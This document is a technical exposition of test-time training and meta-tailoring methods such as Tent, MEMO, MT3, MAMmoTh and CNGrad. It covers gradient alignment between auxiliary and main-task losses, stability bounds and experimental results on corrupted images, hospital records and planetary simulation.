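Gandelsman and colleagues filled in hidden patches with a *masked autoencoder*. An encoder turns the visible patches into features, and a decoder uses these to predict the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels. This method assumes that the visible parts of an image are related closely enough to the hidden parts to constrain them, and that the features needed to fill in an image also help to identify what is in it. Orientation no longer matters, and reconstruction helped even on the five classes where rotation did harm.

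The two tasks have to share features here too, so Gandelsman and colleagues took an encoder already trained for reconstruction, froze it, and trained only a classification head on top. Without test-time training, a model whose encoder is also trained for recognition does better, scoring 34.4% against 32.1% averaged over the severe ImageNet-C corruptions. But it works poorly with test-time training, because the encoder acquires features that only recognition uses, and the reconstruction steps then degrade those features even though the head relies on them.

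Gains on ImageNet-C averaged 11 points but varied widely. Accuracy rose from 18.4% to 36.9% on glass blur, but only from 6.4% to 9.8% on low contrast. The method also helped with shifts that weren't computer-generated. It raised accuracy from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard models get wrong, and from 31.3% to 38.9% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and origami. It helped much less with classifying a century of American yearbook portraits by gender. Models trained on photographs from one period and tested on the most recent quarter gained between 0.2 and 1.2 points. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction isn't guaranteed to produce useful features for every task.

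They also give a theoretical example in which reconstruction has to help, using linear models throughout. The inputs vary most along one direction, and the label is proportional to the position along it. At prediction time, an unknown rotation or reflection corrupts the input. The frozen model goes on measuring along the old direction. The adapted model mixes the covariance matrix Σ of the training data (a table of how the inputs vary together) with the one corrupted query x̃:

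M = (1 − m) Σ + m x̃x̃ᵀ

It then measures along the direction in which M varies most. At m = 0 this is the frozen model, which is biased towards the training data. At m = 1 it ignores the training data and depends on a single example, so its variance is high. Gandelsman and colleagues prove that some m above zero gives a smaller expected error than m = 0. So at least one auxiliary task helps without the assumption of aligned gradients. However, the proof doesn't give the right value of m, and few real corruptions are rotations of the input space.

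### Making the model more confident

Some losses can be computed from the prediction alone. A classifier assigns a probability p_k to each class k, and the *entropy* of its prediction, −Σ p_k ln p_k, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Tent, a method that Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and others published in 2021, lowers this entropy at prediction time by adjusting only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the features. It needs no second branch or special training, so it works on many existing classifiers.

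The assumption is that confident predictions are mostly correct. Suppose a model gives a photograph a 60% probability of being a dog and 40% of being a cat, and the inner loop pushes this to 90% and 10%. The main-task loss, −ln p, falls from 0.51 to 0.11 if the photograph shows a dog, but rises from 0.92 to 2.30 if it shows a cat. With two classes, the gradients of the auxiliary and main-task losses are aligned exactly when the model is already right.

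Lowering the entropy of a single two-class prediction reinforces the model's answer and can't correct it. Let z be the dog's score minus the cat's, so that the model answers "dog" when z is positive, and let p be the probability of a dog. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z p(1 − p), so a small gradient descent step always pushes z further from zero. In a batch, the predictions share weights, so those that are confident and correct can move the weights in a way that fixes the doubtful ones.

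Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the alignment of Tent's gradients directly. They used the labels to compute

α = ⟨g_aux, g_main⟩ / ‖g_main‖²

On shuffled images, α was positive on all three benchmarks they tried, and Tent improved accuracy on every corruption. They then made successive ImageNet-C images more and more correlated, like frames in a video.

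| Correlation between successive images | Alignment α | Change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions on which Tent helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (shuffled) | +0.171 | +14.66 | 15 of 15 |
| Mild | +0.157 | +13.65 | 15 of 15 |
| Strong | +0.090 | +3.61 | 12 of 15 |
| Very strong | −0.028 | −12.65 | 0 of 15 |

Changing only the order of the images, with the same model, turned a large gain into a collapse. A likely reason is that Tent treats each batch as a sample of the new conditions. If a batch contains mostly one kind of object, Tent adapts to that object as well as to the damage.

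Zhou and colleagues also write that stronger alignment goes with larger gains. That holds within the table but not between benchmarks. CIFAR-10-C had the weakest alignment of the three (0.066) and the largest gain (23.0 points), while CIFAR-100-C had the strongest (0.705) and the smallest gain (14.1 points). This may be partly because Tent also recalculates the averages in the normalisation layers from each new batch, which can improve accuracy without any gradient step. α doesn't measure this effect.

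Their theory concerns how long adaptation takes. They define *recovery complexity* as the number of steps after a shift until the model's excess loss stays below a target ε with high probability. "Excess" here is relative to the weights that minimise the auxiliary loss, so a model can recover fully in this sense and still predict badly. If the alignment is perfect apart from its strength α, the number of steps grows in proportion to

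C / (B α² ε)

up to a logarithmic factor, where B is the batch size and C is 1 for independent inputs and larger for correlated ones. Halving the alignment therefore quadruples the recovery time. In a simulation with a single weight, recovery took 19 steps at α = 0.2, 77 at 0.1 and 322 at 0.05. If the auxiliary gradient also has a systematic error, it sets a floor under the loss that extra steps can't remove. All of this assumes that α is positive. Correlated inputs slow recovery in the theory by making each batch less informative, but the theory doesn't predict that they will turn the alignment negative, as happened in the experiment.

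### Agreement between altered copies

MEMO, by Zhang and colleagues, makes altered copies of a single query to get something like a batch. It then lowers the entropy of the model's average prediction across the copies. This entropy equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a term for how much they disagree, so lowering it pushes the predictions to be more confident and to agree with each other.

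Averaging the model's predictions over altered copies of a photograph avoids relying on a single prediction. If the model rates the original 55% cat, but its average for the copies is 60% dog, the training step pushes it towards dog and may correct the answer. This works only if the model makes different mistakes on different copies. If the same fault misleads it on every copy, the step makes it more certain of a wrong answer.

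The alterations also have to leave the true answer unchanged, and which ones do depends on the task. Mirroring a photograph of a dog is harmless, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, and changing the colours of a tomato may change whether it looks ripe. A list of the alterations that can't affect the answer specifies most of the auxiliary loss.

### Laws that the answer must obey

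Where physics, geometry or accounting constrains the answer, the auxiliary loss can measure how far a prediction violates the constraint. Let c(ŷ) be the violation for a prediction ŷ, let the loss be c², and suppose the true answer y satisfies the law exactly, so that c(y) = 0. For a prediction close to the truth, c(ŷ) is approximately ∇c·(ŷ − y). The inner product between the gradient of c² and the gradient of half the squared error, both taken with respect to the prediction, is then

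2c ∇c·(ŷ − y) ≈ 2c²

This can't be negative. When the prediction is near the right answer, reducing the violation moves it closer, and if there is no violation, the prediction doesn't change. Entropy lacks this property, because a confident wrong answer has low entropy no matter how close the right one was.

The argument has gaps. The approximation fails when the prediction is far from the truth, which is how conserving energy could send a drifting body backwards in the example with one weight. The inner loop also changes the weights rather than the prediction itself, and a network with many outputs can remove the violation by making some outputs better and others worse. Once the prediction satisfies the law, the loss cannot correct any errors that remain.

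The law also has to hold in the data. Suppose friction slows a body from a velocity of 2 to 1.9 and the model correctly predicts 1.9. A loss that penalizes changes in kinetic energy will push this prediction back towards 2. Measurement noise has a similar effect, because even the recorded true answer then violates the law slightly. A designer can check for both problems by computing the auxiliary loss on the true answers in the training data. If it isn't close to zero, the constraint is wrong or needs a tolerance.

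### Tasks that pull the shared layers apart

A *contrastive* loss extends the idea of agreement by training a network to give two altered copies of an image similar features, and different images different features. This requires other images for comparison, and it pushes the features of every other image away, even if that image belongs to the same class. In an evenly mixed batch of 128 images from ten classes, about a dozen others share each image's class, and a classifier would do better if the features of all these images were close together.

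Barbeau and colleagues use this loss in CTA, their alternative to the Y-shaped network. They argue that adapting a Y-shaped network can move its features away from those its classifier was trained on. To test this, they trained a Y-shaped network on the same two losses and measured how far its features on corrupted images were from the classifier's training features. Twenty iterations of adaptation increased the distance from 83 to 108. In CTA, the distance fell from 192 to 190. The sizes of distances in different networks aren't comparable, so only the directions of change mean much, and CTA's decrease is slight. Barbeau and colleagues also measured features and didn't compute the inner product of the gradients.

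Their ablation is more convincing. When they skipped the stage that matches the two networks' features and only trained a classifier on the network that had learned without labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C after adaptation was 82.9%, against 87.4% for the full method. Judging the preparation by accuracy before adaptation can be misleading. On TinyImageNet-C, a similar benchmark with 200 classes, the matched network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one before adaptation, at 24.7% against 25.5%, but adaptation raised its accuracy to 41.8%.

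A designer who keeps the Y-shaped network has to decide how much weight to give the auxiliary loss in joint training. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, work this out for a network that learns from noisy labels produced by another network of the same design. It minimises L_main + λ L_aux. If both networks are linear and the learning rate is small, the final error on the main task, relative to training without the auxiliary task, is

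1 − ρ² λ(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

The correlation between the two heads' weights is ρ. The best weight λ for the auxiliary loss is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, whatever the value of ρ. At that setting, the error falls by 17% if the heads coincide (ρ = 1) but by only 4% if ρ is 0.5. Above λ = 1, the auxiliary task increases the error. With nonlinear networks the best λ varies, but it was no higher than 0.41 in most of the cases tested.

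One shouldn't take 0.41 as a rule for test-time training. The theory assumes that one set of shared weights solves both tasks perfectly, so it excludes the harmful case in the one-weight example, where the tasks had different solutions. Within the theory, the auxiliary task helps only by balancing noise against the speed of learning. The formula also predicts no benefit when the two losses are weighted equally, yet Sun and colleagues weighted them equally and joint training still reduced their error. Real auxiliary tasks evidently help in other ways, probably by teaching the network better features. As the theory predicts, though, a loosely related task helps little, and it is easy to give it too much weight.

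### Choosing what to hide in a patient's record

Lu and Nemati (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, tried to build the alignment into the loss. Their model uses hospital records to predict whether a patient in intensive care will need a ventilator within 24 hours. They trained it on 24,943 hospital stays at one site and tested it on later patients there, on patients at a second site, and on a sample from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, so such models often do worse at a new hospital.

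The auxiliary task is to reconstruct a record after replacing some of its entries with values drawn from across the dataset. If the entries are picked at random, much of the training goes to reconstructing measurements irrelevant to ventilation. Lu and Nemati therefore score each measurement by how sensitive the main prediction is to it, and replace high-scoring entries more often. To reconstruct these, the network has to use features that the main task depends on. For each patient, the inner loop updates the encoder for five steps and then resets the weights. The full method also keeps the patient's features near four typical patterns from the training data.

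The table gives the area under the curve, in percent. This is the chance that the model ranks a patient who went on to need a ventilator above one who didn't, so random guessing would score 50.

| Patients | Frozen model | Tent | Random masking | Relevance masking | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site, later patients | 84.01 | 82.19 | 82.55 | 84.61 | 85.02 |
| Second site | 83.75 | 83.06 | 82.81 | 83.98 | 84.10 |
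| MIMIC-IV | 75.28 | 74.34 | 76.45 | 76.84 | 77.17 |

Ordinary test-time training with random masking did worse than the frozen model at two of the three sites, and Tent did worse at all three. Relevance masking turned those losses into small gains of 0.35 to 1.9 points over the frozen model. But a version with random masking and the four typical patterns did almost as well (84.54, 83.84 and 76.79), so the benefit doesn't come from relevance masking alone. Lu and Nemati report standard errors below 0.1, but these come from repeating the adaptation on the same patients. Only 104 of the later patients at the first site needed a ventilator, and a different 104 could easily have changed the result by more than the gain.

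They support the design with a bound showing that, under certain assumptions, the error on the main task is at most half the uncertainty about the main label that remains once the auxiliary label is known. The bound is a poor guide to choosing a loss. In rotation prediction, the program picks the angle at random, so the angle reveals nothing about the object and the bound is useless. Adapting by rotation prediction often works anyway, because the two tasks are related through the features they need, and the gradients reflect this relationship.

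### Measuring alignment before deployment

Nobody can measure alignment on a live query, but a designer with some labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on can estimate it in an afternoon. The procedure is short:

1. Load the starting weights and pick the layers that the inner loop will change.
2. For each labelled example, compute g_aux exactly as the inner loop would, with the same alterations, masks and batch size.
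3. Compute g_main at the same weights, using the label.
4. Record the inner product, the lengths of both gradients, and the cosine, ⟨g_aux, g_main⟩ / (‖g_aux‖ ‖g_main‖).
5. Take the step, and record how much the main-task loss actually changes.

The cosine is the number to use for comparing candidate losses. Zhou and colleagues' ratio α is less suitable because multiplying an auxiliary loss by ten also multiplies α by ten, without making the loss any better. However, α is useful for setting the learning rate η, since a small step should lower the main-task loss by about η α ‖g_main‖².

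Step 5 shows whether the main-task loss goes down, but the inner product from the other steps is still needed to tell two kinds of failure apart. If the inner product is positive and the main-task loss still rises, the step was too long, and a lower learning rate should fix it. If the inner product is negative, a lower learning rate will only reduce the damage, and the designer needs a different loss or different layers. When the inner loop takes several steps, repeating the measurement after each one is worthwhile, because an inner product that is positive at the starting weights may become negative later.

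For a method that adapts to one query at a time, the share of examples with a positive inner product is more informative than the average, especially when reported separately for each class and each source of data. In the video frames, there was an average gain even though one class gained nothing. For a method that adapts to batches, both gradients should be computed on whole batches, in the order in which the inputs will arrive. If Zhou and colleagues had measured Tent's alignment only on shuffled images, they would have found a value of +0.171 and no sign of the collapse.

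The hardest part is finding labelled examples that resemble the conditions of use. Examples from the training source can show that a task is too easy or that the data violate a constraint, but alignment on them may not hold when the data shift. A reasonable substitute is to leave one hospital, camera or year out of training, measure alignment on it, and repeat with others. If the sign of the alignment varies among them, the designer has no good reason to expect positive alignment at a new site.

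## Training the starting weights for adaptation

Gradient alignment depends on the model's weights, so if the inner loop doesn't help, a developer can keep the auxiliary loss and train the starting weights differently. Ordinary training and joint training both minimise losses computed without running the inner loop. Meta-tailoring runs the inner loop on every training example and minimises the main-task loss of the adapted model.

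The one-weight network in which adaptation did harm shows how different the results can be. Its auxiliary head is −0.5 and its auxiliary label is 0.1, so the auxiliary loss pulls a towards −0.2, although the right answer is a = 1. The inner loop takes one step of size 1.

| Preparation | Starting a | Main-task loss, frozen | Adapted a | Main-task loss, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.045 |
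| Joint training | 0.76 | 0.029 | 0.52 | 0.115 |
| Meta-tailoring | 1.4 | 0.08 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary training finds the model that performs best when frozen, but the inner step then makes it worse. Joint training moves *a* partway towards −0.2 before the inner step moves it further in the same direction. Meta-tailoring starts *a* beyond the right answer, and the inner step brings it back.

But the adapted model here is no better than a frozen model with a = 1, because the outer loop has only learned to cancel a predictable update. Adaptation helps only if the update varies from query to query in a way that corresponds to the errors of the starting weights.

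### The objective and the algorithm

Write τ(θ, x) for the adapted weights that the inner loop produces from starting weights θ and query x. Meta-tailoring solves

minimise over θ: Σ L_main(f_τ(θ, x_i)(x_i), y_i)

The auxiliary loss appears only inside τ, so, unlike in joint training, the designer doesn't have to choose its weight relative to the main-task loss. The inner learning rate and the number of steps determine its influence instead.

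Alet and colleagues give an algorithm for this called MAMmoTh (Model-Agnostic Meta-Tailoring). With one inner step, it runs as follows:

1. Set θ to random values.
2. Draw a batch of labelled examples (x_i, y_i).
3. For each example, take an inner step from the same θ: θ_i = θ − λ_tailor ∇L_aux(θ, x_i).
4. Predict each x_i with its own weights θ_i, compare the prediction with y_i, and add up the main-task losses.
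5. Take an outer step: θ ← θ − λ_sup ∇_θ Σ L_main(f_θi(x_i), y_i).
6. Return to step 2 until training is finished, then keep θ as the starting weights.

Step 3 doesn't use the label, so the program can repeat it exactly when a real query arrives. Step 5 updates the shared θ, and the program throws the individual θ_i away. Since each θ_i depends on θ, the gradient in step 5 has to pass through the inner step. By the chain rule, one example contributes

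(I − λ_tailor H_i) g_i

where g_i is the gradient of the main-task loss at the adapted weights, H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of the auxiliary loss at θ, and I is the identity matrix. In the one-weight network, H is 0.25 and the factor in brackets is 0.75. Starting from a = 1, the adapted weight is 0.7, so g is −0.3 and the outer gradient is −0.225. The outer step therefore raises a, and training continues until a reaches 1.4.

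### What meta-tailoring takes from meta-learning

MAMmoTh adapts MAML, an algorithm that Finn, Abbeel and Levine designed for learning new tasks from a few labelled examples (*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, 2017). MAML trains on many small tasks. In each task, the inner loop takes a gradient step on a few examples, and the outer loop measures the adapted model's loss on other examples from the same task.

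One MAML experiment shows why ordinary training can prepare a network poorly for adaptation. Each task was to learn a sine wave with its own height and phase from a handful of points. Pre-training a network on all the waves together gave it contradictory outputs for the same input, and it overfitted badly when fine-tuned on five points of a new wave. The network trained with MAML fitted the new wave, and could continue the curve into the other half of the input range even when all the points lay in one half. It also kept improving over further gradient steps, although it had been trained for only one.

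Meta-tailoring uses the same example in both loops but a different loss in each, whereas MAML uses the same loss on different examples. Alet and colleagues describe meta-tailoring as the extreme case of meta-learning in which each prediction is its own task. An ordinary labelled dataset is therefore enough, without a collection of related tasks.

The change also makes the outer-loop problem harder. In MAML, the inner gradient comes from labelled examples of the task that the outer loop measures, so it usually points in a useful direction. In meta-tailoring, the outer loop has to find weights at which lowering the auxiliary loss improves the answer. If the auxiliary loss is badly chosen, there may be no such weights that outperform a good frozen model.

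### Meta-training for damaged images

*MT3* (Bartler, Bühler and colleagues, 2021) compared all three preparations on corrupted photographs. Its auxiliary loss is a version of BYOL ("Bootstrap Your Own Latent"), a self-supervised method that trains a network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image, without contrasting them with other images. MT3 makes two altered copies of each image. The network being adapted predicts, from one copy, the features that the network with its starting weights computes from the other, and then does the same with the copies swapped.

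Each training task consists of eight images. The program applies the same random mixture of blur, brightness change and noise to all eight, and picks a new mixture for the next task, so each task imitates a small distribution shift. One inner step adapts the weights to the eight images together. The outer loop then lowers the classification loss of the adapted network, averaged over four such tasks. For a real query, the program makes 32 pairs of altered copies of the image, takes one adaptation step, predicts, and discards the adapted weights.

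MT3 departs slightly from the meta-tailoring objective. Its outer loss includes the auxiliary loss, multiplied by 0.1, because the classification loss doesn't directly train the layers that only the auxiliary task uses. It also adapts to eight different images during training, but to copies of a single image at test time.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, at the highest severity of corruption. CIFAR-100-C is the equivalent of CIFAR-10-C with 100 classes.

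| Preparation | CIFAR-10-C, frozen | CIFAR-10-C, adapted | CIFAR-100-C, frozen | CIFAR-100-C, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.3 | not tested | 32.8 | not tested |
| Joint training | 74.0 | 73.5 | 39.4 | 39.1 |
| Meta-training (MT3) | 71.4 | 75.6 | 39.3 | 40.3 |

On CIFAR-10-C, adaptation made the jointly trained network worse on nine of the 15 corruptions, and taking ten steps instead of one lowered its average accuracy further. The same adaptation improved the meta-trained network on all 15. Sun and colleagues had found that adaptation helped after joint training when the auxiliary task was predicting rotation, so whether joint training is adequate depends on the auxiliary loss.

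The 4.2-point gain from adaptation overstates the advantage of meta-training, because the meta-trained network started 2.6 points below the jointly trained one. On CIFAR-10-C, MT3 scored 1.6 points higher than the best frozen alternative, with higher accuracy on eight corruptions and lower accuracy on seven. On CIFAR-100-C it scored 0.9 points higher. The jointly trained network was trained on the same blurred and noisy images, so they can't explain MT3's lead. They probably explain part of the ten-point gap between ordinary and joint training, since the test corruptions also include blur, noise and brightness changes.

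Alet and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of a frozen network, then adapted the network to each query by predicting rotation. Accuracy fell, and it fell further as they raised the inner learning rate. They blame adaptation for moving the features away from those the classifier was trained on, a problem Barbeau and colleagues raised about Y-shaped networks. Meta-tailoring avoids this mismatch by training the classifier on adapted features from the start. This explanation also fits MT3's results, but Alet and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate it, because the meta-tailored model used a contrastive loss and the other model used rotation.

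### The same comparison in language models

In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) compare starting weights while keeping the auxiliary loss the same. In a small demonstration, they removed a language model's attention layers, which normally give it access to earlier text. With its weights frozen, the model then predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from only the token before it. The inner loop gives the model some memory by taking a gradient step on each token once it has appeared, which stores information about the text in the weights.

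This adaptation did only slightly better than the frozen network when the starting weights came from ordinary training, but almost as well as a model with full attention when they were trained through the inner loop. The inner loop here lowers the main-task loss itself, since each token, once it arrives, is the label for the model's prediction of it. A poorly chosen auxiliary task therefore can't explain the small gain with ordinary starting weights, and the starting weights can matter a great deal even when the loss is the right one.

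Unexpectedly, their larger models also predicted roughly the first thousand tokens of a text better than a full-attention model running the same computation, before taking any inner steps. Tandon and colleagues suggest that weights which are about to change need to suit only the text at hand, while permanent weights have to suit everything that may follow. Alet and colleagues also found that their meta-tailored planetary model beat the ordinary one before any inner steps. In MT3, however, the unadapted meta-trained network was worse than the jointly trained one. Meta-training can therefore improve or degrade the unadapted model, so this effect needs to be measured separately.

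In a newer method, the outer loop also shapes the inner loop's training data. In *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (Kaya and Rui, 2026), a language model generates practice examples for each mathematics problem and updates itself on them. The outer loop backpropagates the loss on the final answer through those updates and rewards the model for generating examples that helped.

### Adapting only scales and shifts

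MAMmoTh gives every query its own copy of all the weights. This is awkward on a graphics processor, which is fast because it multiplies a whole batch of inputs by one shared weight matrix. Alet and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the JAX software library could handle different weights for each example, but that they knew of no efficient way to do it in PyTorch or TensorFlow.

Their alternative, CNGrad, adds two numbers to each hidden unit: a scale γ and a shift β. If the unit's output was h, it becomes

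γh + β

Every scale γ starts at 1 and every shift β at 0, so a developer can add them to a model, even one already trained, without changing its predictions. The inner loop then adjusts only the scales and shifts, and the outer loop trains all the other weights, w.

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples and give each example its own γ = 1 and β = 0 for every hidden unit.
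2. Take one gradient step on the auxiliary loss with respect to γ and β.
3. With the new γ and β, compute the gradient of the main-task loss with respect to w, and add it to a running total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of inner steps.
5. Update w once, using the total.

The total includes the main-task loss after every inner step, so training prepares the model to stop after any of them. At prediction time, the program resets γ to 1 and β to 0, repeats step 2 the chosen number of times, then predicts.

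Queries can now share the largest part of the computation. The processor multiplies the whole batch by the same w, then multiplies each query's hidden values by that query's own scales and adds its own shifts. If a layer of 512 units feeds another of the same size, the connections between them have 262,144 weights, so separate copies for 100 queries would need about 26 million numbers. Scales and shifts for one such layer take 1,024 numbers per query, or about 100,000 for all 100.

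A single backward pass also computes every query's gradient. Each query's auxiliary loss depends only on that query's scales and shifts, so differentiating the sum of the losses gives the same gradients as processing the queries one at a time. This fails if a layer mixes the queries, as batch normalisation does when it averages over the batch. The program must also sum the losses, not average them, or the inner steps will shrink as the batch grows.

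Which weights to adapt may depend on the type of network. When Tandon and colleagues adapted the normalisation, attention and embedding layers of their language models, the outer loop became unstable, so they froze these layers and adapted only ordinary fully connected layers in the last quarter of the network. CNGrad adds its own scales and shifts instead of adapting existing normalisation layers, but its evidence comes from much smaller models, so it might also become unstable in models as large as theirs.

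### Whether to differentiate through the inner loop

The weights w affect the final prediction both directly and through the auxiliary gradient, which determines the scales and shifts. A *second-order* version of CNGrad accounts for both effects, which requires second derivatives. A *first-order* version treats the scales and shifts as constants. It trains the rest of the network to predict well with whatever adjustments the inner loop makes, but not to make those adjustments more useful.

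With several inner steps, the outer loop can also, as a compromise, differentiate through each step but stop the gradient before it reaches the previous one. Alet and colleagues took this idea from WarpGrad.

| Version | What the outer gradient ignores | Computation kept in memory | Stability in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | the effect of w on the scales and shifts | none of the inner loop | highest |
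| Second-order, stopped between steps | the effect of earlier steps on later ones | the latest inner step | intermediate |
| Second-order throughout | nothing | every inner step | lowest |

Stopping the gradient between steps saves memory and reduces noise, but it introduces a bias, because doing what is best at each step doesn't always lead to the best result after all of them.

In the planetary experiment, second-order training diverged with an inner learning rate of 0.001, so Alet and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.0001. It then cut the error by about 20%, compared with about 35% for first-order training at the higher rate. The second-order gradient, though better in theory, can therefore be harder to use. The comparison doesn't show that second derivatives are harmful, because the learning rates also differed by a factor of ten.

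Finn and colleagues found that MAML was almost as accurate without second derivatives. On a standard test of recognising new kinds of objects, the first-order version scored 48.1% with one example per class and the full version scored 48.7%. With five examples, both scored about 63.1%. The first-order version's network computation was roughly 33% faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that common networks are almost linear over short distances, which makes many second derivatives close to zero. Second derivatives may matter more for meta-tailoring, because MAML's inner loop already uses labels and so depends less on the outer loop to make the inner gradient useful.

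*Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) uses MAML to adapt a hand-gesture recognition model to new recordings of electrical activity in the muscles. Adaptation typically converged within 30 to 40 gradient steps, but took only about 20 with the second-order version. This inner loop also used labels, so the result doesn't settle whether the second-order version is better for meta-tailoring either.

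Computing second derivatives takes more memory and time as the inner loop gets longer. By default, software keeps the weights from every inner step to work backwards through them. Tandon and colleagues save memory by keeping only some and recomputing the rest, which takes extra time. On texts of 8,000 tokens, their training took 3.4 times as long as training a full-attention model, partly because the usual fast attention code doesn't support second derivatives. At 128,000 tokens, it was 1.2 times as fast as full attention, but most training uses short texts. They propose starting with an ordinary pre-trained model and meta-training it only at the end, though they haven't tested this.

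### A bound on the error after adaptation

Alet and colleagues bound the loss on new queries with *uniform stability*, which limits how much any one training example can affect a prediction. Let S and S′ be two training sets of n examples that differ in a single example, and let θ_x,S be the weights obtained by training on S and adapting to x. The method is uniformly ζ-stable if, for every such pair of sets and every possible example (x, y),

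|L_main(f_θx,S(x), y) − L_main(f_θx,S′(x), y)| ≤ ζ/n

If the main-task loss is never greater than c, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the expected loss on a new query is at most

J = (average main-task loss on the training examples after adaptation) + ζ/n + (2ζ + c) √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The proof considers the gap between the expected loss and the training loss. Replacing one training example changes this gap by at most (2ζ + c)/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity is likely to be from its average when no single example affects it much, then gives the square-root term. The average gap is at most ζ/n, because a new query and a training example come from the same source and swapping them changes the loss by at most ζ/n.

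For example, with 10,000 training examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the expected loss exceeds the adapted training loss by at most 0.037 if ζ is 1. This bound rises to 0.26 if ζ is 10 and to about 2.5 if ζ is 100. The last bound is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. The theorem assumes that ζ is known and doesn't give its value for any particular network.

A frozen model has a bound of exactly the same form, with one θ in place of the adapted weights. Running the inner loop therefore doesn't improve the guarantee by itself. An improvement has to come from a lower training loss after adaptation, a smaller ζ, or the auxiliary loss, which enters through a second bound. Suppose some function φ turns the auxiliary loss into an upper limit on the main-task loss, at least on average, and let A be the expected value of φ(L_aux) after adaptation. The full theorem is then

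expected main-task loss ≤ κA + (1 − κ)J

for any κ between 0 and 1. A mixture of two upper bounds is never tighter than the smaller of them. If A is 0.3 and J is 0.2, for instance, κ = 0.5 gives 0.25, while κ = 0 gives 0.2. So the auxiliary loss improves the guarantee through this term only if A is smaller than J, and A is smaller than its counterpart for the frozen model only if adaptation really lowers the auxiliary loss on new queries.

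Finding a useful φ is difficult. If φ has to hold for every setting of the weights, it has to cover the planetary model that returns its input unchanged, whose auxiliary loss is zero. Then φ(0), and therefore A, must be at least as large as that model's error. If φ has to hold only for weights that the inner loop reaches, choosing it requires already knowing how accurate those weights are. Alet and colleagues derive a specific bound for a contrastive loss in two-class problems. In its simplest case, though, the matching examples come from the query's own class, so choosing them would require the query's label.

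Adaptation can reduce ζ when it brings models from slightly different training sets closer together. In the model of the drifting body, which has a single weight θ, energy conservation pulls θ towards either 1 or −1. If two training sets lead to weights of 1.1 and 1.0, one inner step with the earlier learning rate of 0.02 reduces the distance between them from 0.1 to about 0.026. If they lead to 0.1 and −0.1, the same step increases the distance from 0.2 to 0.26. The effect on stability therefore depends on the starting weights as well as the auxiliary loss.

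Alet and colleagues limit these results to meta-tailoring, which performs the same computation in training as at prediction time. The guarantees don't cover plain tailoring or standard test-time training, because ordinary training lowers the loss of the frozen model without controlling the loss after adaptation. The theory also assumes that queries come from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't apply to corrupted photographs or data from new hospitals.

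### What scales and shifts can reach

In the inner loop, CNGrad adjusts only the network's scales and shifts, which are about 1% of a typical network's weights. Alet and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this can bring the auxiliary loss on a query as low as adjusting all the weights could, for almost every setting of w. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights, so adding a little Gaussian noise to w avoids them with probability one.

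The conditions concern the network, its activation function and the copies of the query on which the program computes the auxiliary loss:

- The network is fully connected and has a single output. Each hidden layer has at least as many units as there are copies.
- The activation function is smooth (strictly, real analytic), always increasing, and levels off at a finite value for very negative inputs. The sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent qualify. The common ReLU function doesn't, but a smooth function called softplus can approximate it as closely as one likes.
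- The copies are distinguishable. It is enough that they all differ and have the same length as vectors.
- The auxiliary loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs for these copies.

The proof needs only the last hidden layer. If z_k is the value of unit k there, W_k its connection to the output, and b a constant, the network's output is

Σ_k W_k (γ_k z_k + β_k) + b

This is linear in γ and β. With n copies of the query, there are n such equations, and they are independent for almost every w. We can therefore choose scales and shifts that produce any n outputs, including those that minimise the auxiliary loss. With one copy, a single shift can move the output anywhere.

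The theorem concerns which outputs the inner loop can produce, and the freedom that lets the loop produce the best outputs also lets it produce bad ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the minimum, however many steps it takes, or that the minimum will be a good answer to the main task. It also doesn't cover the planetary model, because that model has many outputs, the positions and velocities of five planets.

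## What tailoring achieved in physics, image classification and certified robustness

The theorem about scales and shifts doesn't cover the planetary model, so only an experiment can show whether adapting the scales and shifts improves that model's predictions. In 2021, Alet and colleagues ran that experiment and three others, on a real pendulum, on photographs, and on a type of classifier that comes with a proof that small changes to an image can't alter its answer.

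### Five planets

The network receives the position, velocity and mass of five planets in a plane and predicts how the positions and velocities will change by the next time step. The motion is chaotic with more than two bodies, and most random arrangements are unstable. Alet and colleagues therefore searched for arrangements that could run for 200 steps in an accurate simulator without a collision or an escaping planet, and kept the first 100 steps of each. The auxiliary loss adds up the absolute changes in the system's energy and momentum, with momentum weighted ten times as heavily so that the two terms are similar in size.

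They tuned the frozen network first, then used the same settings for the tailored one, except for those of the inner loop. They also added the conservation loss to the frozen network's training, which is the conventional way to use an auxiliary loss. This helped even though the training data already obey the laws. The frozen network, which served as the baseline, had a mean squared error of 0.041, and the table shows how much of that error each method removed.

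| Method | Steps at prediction time | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the predicted values directly | 50 | 0.7% ± 0.1 |
| Adapting one set of weights to 6,400 queries | 50 | 3.6% ± 0.2 |
| Tailoring | 1 | 1.9% ± 0.2 |
| Tailoring | 5 | 6.3% ± 0.3 |
| Tailoring | 10 | 7.5% ± 0.1 |
| Meta-tailoring | 0 | 26.3% ± 3.3 |
| Meta-tailoring | 1 | 29.9% ± 3.0 |
| Meta-tailoring | 5 | 35.3% ± 2.6 |
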